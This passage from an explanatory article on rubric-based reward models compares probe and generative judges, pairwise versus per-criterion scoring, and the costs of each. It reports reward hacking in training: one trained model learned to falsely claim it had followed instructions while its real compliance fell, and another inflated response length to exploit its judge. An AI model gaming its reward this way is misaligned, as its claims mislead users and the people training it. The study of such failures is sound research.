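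For the training experiment, Xie and colleagues used science questions with their own rubrics instead of PointRubric. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter language model with different judges. GPT-4o used rubrics to score the model's responses to 100 reserved questions. The average score before training was 0.232.

| Judge used for the reward | Macro-F1 on science criterion checks | Rubric score after training |
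|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B generative judge | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 8B probe was the most accurate on criterion checks but the least useful as a reward for training. A likely reason is that its rewards varied very little. In a sample of eight groups of four responses, it gave every response nearly the maximum reward, with an average standard deviation of 0.0005 within a group, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7B probe. Xie and colleagues fitted the probes used for training separately, on fewer examples, so those versions may differ in accuracy from the ones they tested on criterion checks.

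Variance doesn't explain the whole order, though. The 8B generative judge had an even larger standard deviation, 0.102, but scored lower than the 1.7B probe. That difference may also be noise, since the 95% intervals overlap, running from 0.573 to 0.708 for the probe and from 0.523 to 0.662 for the judge.

The outcome measure also favors the probes, because they learned from GPT-4o's criterion labels and GPT-4o's criterion checks determined the final scores. Other evidence suggests the improvement over the untrained model is real. In a blind comparison, a member of the research team preferred the responses of the model trained with the 1.7B probe in 72 of 100 cases and those of the untrained model in 6. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, also rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. Neither test compared the 1.7B probe with the 8B generative judge.

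### Judges that disagree

The choice of judge also matters when the judge gives an overall score based on a rubric. *Judging the Judges* (October 2026) trained the same language model with each of five judges, keeping the rubrics the same. The resulting models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training.

Averaging the ratings of two judges gave a score of 0.307, which was worse than using the better judge alone. When the judges' ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, the researchers then replaced the response's reward with the average for its group, so that the response had no effect on training. This affected about 5% of responses and raised the score to 0.347.

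Another rule gave more weight to confident judges. If a judge's probabilities for the ratings from 1 to 5 have variance $v$, its weight is $1/(1+v)$. A judge that is certain of a 4 gets a weight of 1, while one that is evenly split between 2 and 4 gets 0.5. Combining this rule with the disagreement rule gave the best HealthBench score, 0.364. However, GPT-4o-mini was one of the two judges and also graded the final test. On GPQA Diamond, which has fixed answers, the best combination scored 41.2%, compared with 40.6% for the best single judge.

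A judge's accuracy also doesn't show what a language model will learn to exploit. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, 97% of the final responses reached 4,000 characters, up from 4% before training. With GPT-4o-mini, a length penalty cut the average response from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314. This part of the test cut off long responses, which probably made the penalty look more helpful.

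### ReVeR: accuracy, selection and training

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, compared reward models on pairwise accuracy, best-of-N selection and training. Their model, ReVeR, writes a rubric from the prompt alone and scores each response separately. It can run a short program to count words or letters. Its rubrics contain hard rules, which a response either meets or fails, and principles, which the judge rates from 0 to 100. If a response meets $h$ hard rules and its ratings on the principles average $m$, its score is

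$$S=h+\frac{m}{101}$$

The second term is always below 1, so principles affect the ranking only among responses that meet the same number of hard rules. Suppose politeness is a principle and the other four criteria for the water notice are hard rules. Responses A and B each meet three hard rules. If A gets 80 for politeness and B gets 20, their scores are 3.79 and 3.20.

In the selection test, a language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model selected one. ReVeR's selections scored 85.1% on IFEval, 9.8 points above a single response. Always selecting the best response would give the largest possible gain. ReVeR achieved 67% of that gain, and the strongest competing reward model achieved 41% of it.

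For the training test, Liu and Wang used GRPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For DPO, each reward model picked the best and worst of eight responses. The two competing reward models are pairwise rubric judges. The last two columns show average results on instruction following and general helpfulness.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | After DPO | After GRPO |
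|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | not applicable | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 63.9% | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 66.3% | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR, first version | 68.1% | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR, rubric writer trained further | 69.1% | 57.4 | 57.4 |

Accuracy predicts the DPO results fairly well but does not predict the failure of Rubric-ARM under GRPO. The language model trained this way learned to claim that it had followed the instructions. It explicitly claimed compliance in 56 of its 541 IFEval responses, up from one before training. The share of prompts where it met every constraint, the strictest measure, fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. DPO may have been safer because it used a fixed set of responses, whereas GRPO keeps rewarding new ones, including any that exploit the judge's errors.

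A program that counts words isn't affected by a response's claim that it followed the instructions. In one test pair, the prompt required at least 15 uses of the letter "p". Response A had 16 and B had 13. ReVeR counted them and preferred A in all six runs, while Rubric-ARM preferred B in both orders in all three repeats.

The results don't isolate the effect of scoring responses separately, because ReVeR also has different training data, rubrics and tools. Liu and Wang trained its rubric writer further by rewarding it when its rubric put a labeled pair of responses in the right order. Average accuracy rose by one point, which hid a drop in agreement with experts' criteria on instruction-following prompts, from an F1 of 46.3 to 38.1. The rubric writer replaced some explicit requirements with graded principles, which produce fewer ties.

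### What each format costs

The number of criterion checks grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the number of pairs grows roughly with its square. With $N$ responses and $k$ criteria, separate checks take $kN$ calls and comparing all pairs takes $N(N-1)/2$. For five criteria, this gives:

| Method | 8 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one call per response | 8 | 16 |
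| One call per criterion | 40 | 80 |
| All pairs, one order | 28 | 120 |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 240 |

Separate checks therefore need fewer calls than single-order comparisons once there are more than 11 responses. Comparison calls also tend to cost more because the judge reads two responses. With eight responses, the judge reads a response 56 times across the 28 comparisons, compared with 40 times for the separate checks.

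Best-of-N selection can use a knockout tournament instead of comparing every pair. This takes 7 comparisons for 8 responses, or 15 for 16, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best response. If the judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the best of eight responses wins all three rounds only 51% of the time. A knockout also leaves most responses without a precise rank, so it suits selection better than training.

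How long each call takes also matters. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, judging took 2.33 hours with the 1.7B probe and 24.98 hours with the 8B generative judge. Using the probe cut total training time by only about a fifth, from 11.2 hours to 8.9, because many judging calls ran in parallel and the other steps took just as long.

Extra comparisons may still be worthwhile when a small improvement matters. In the selection test by Wen and colleagues, GPT-5-mini needed eight calls per prompt to check every response against the whole list of constraints, and the responses it selected met 83.8% of them. Comparing every pair took 28 calls, and the selected responses met 85.7%.
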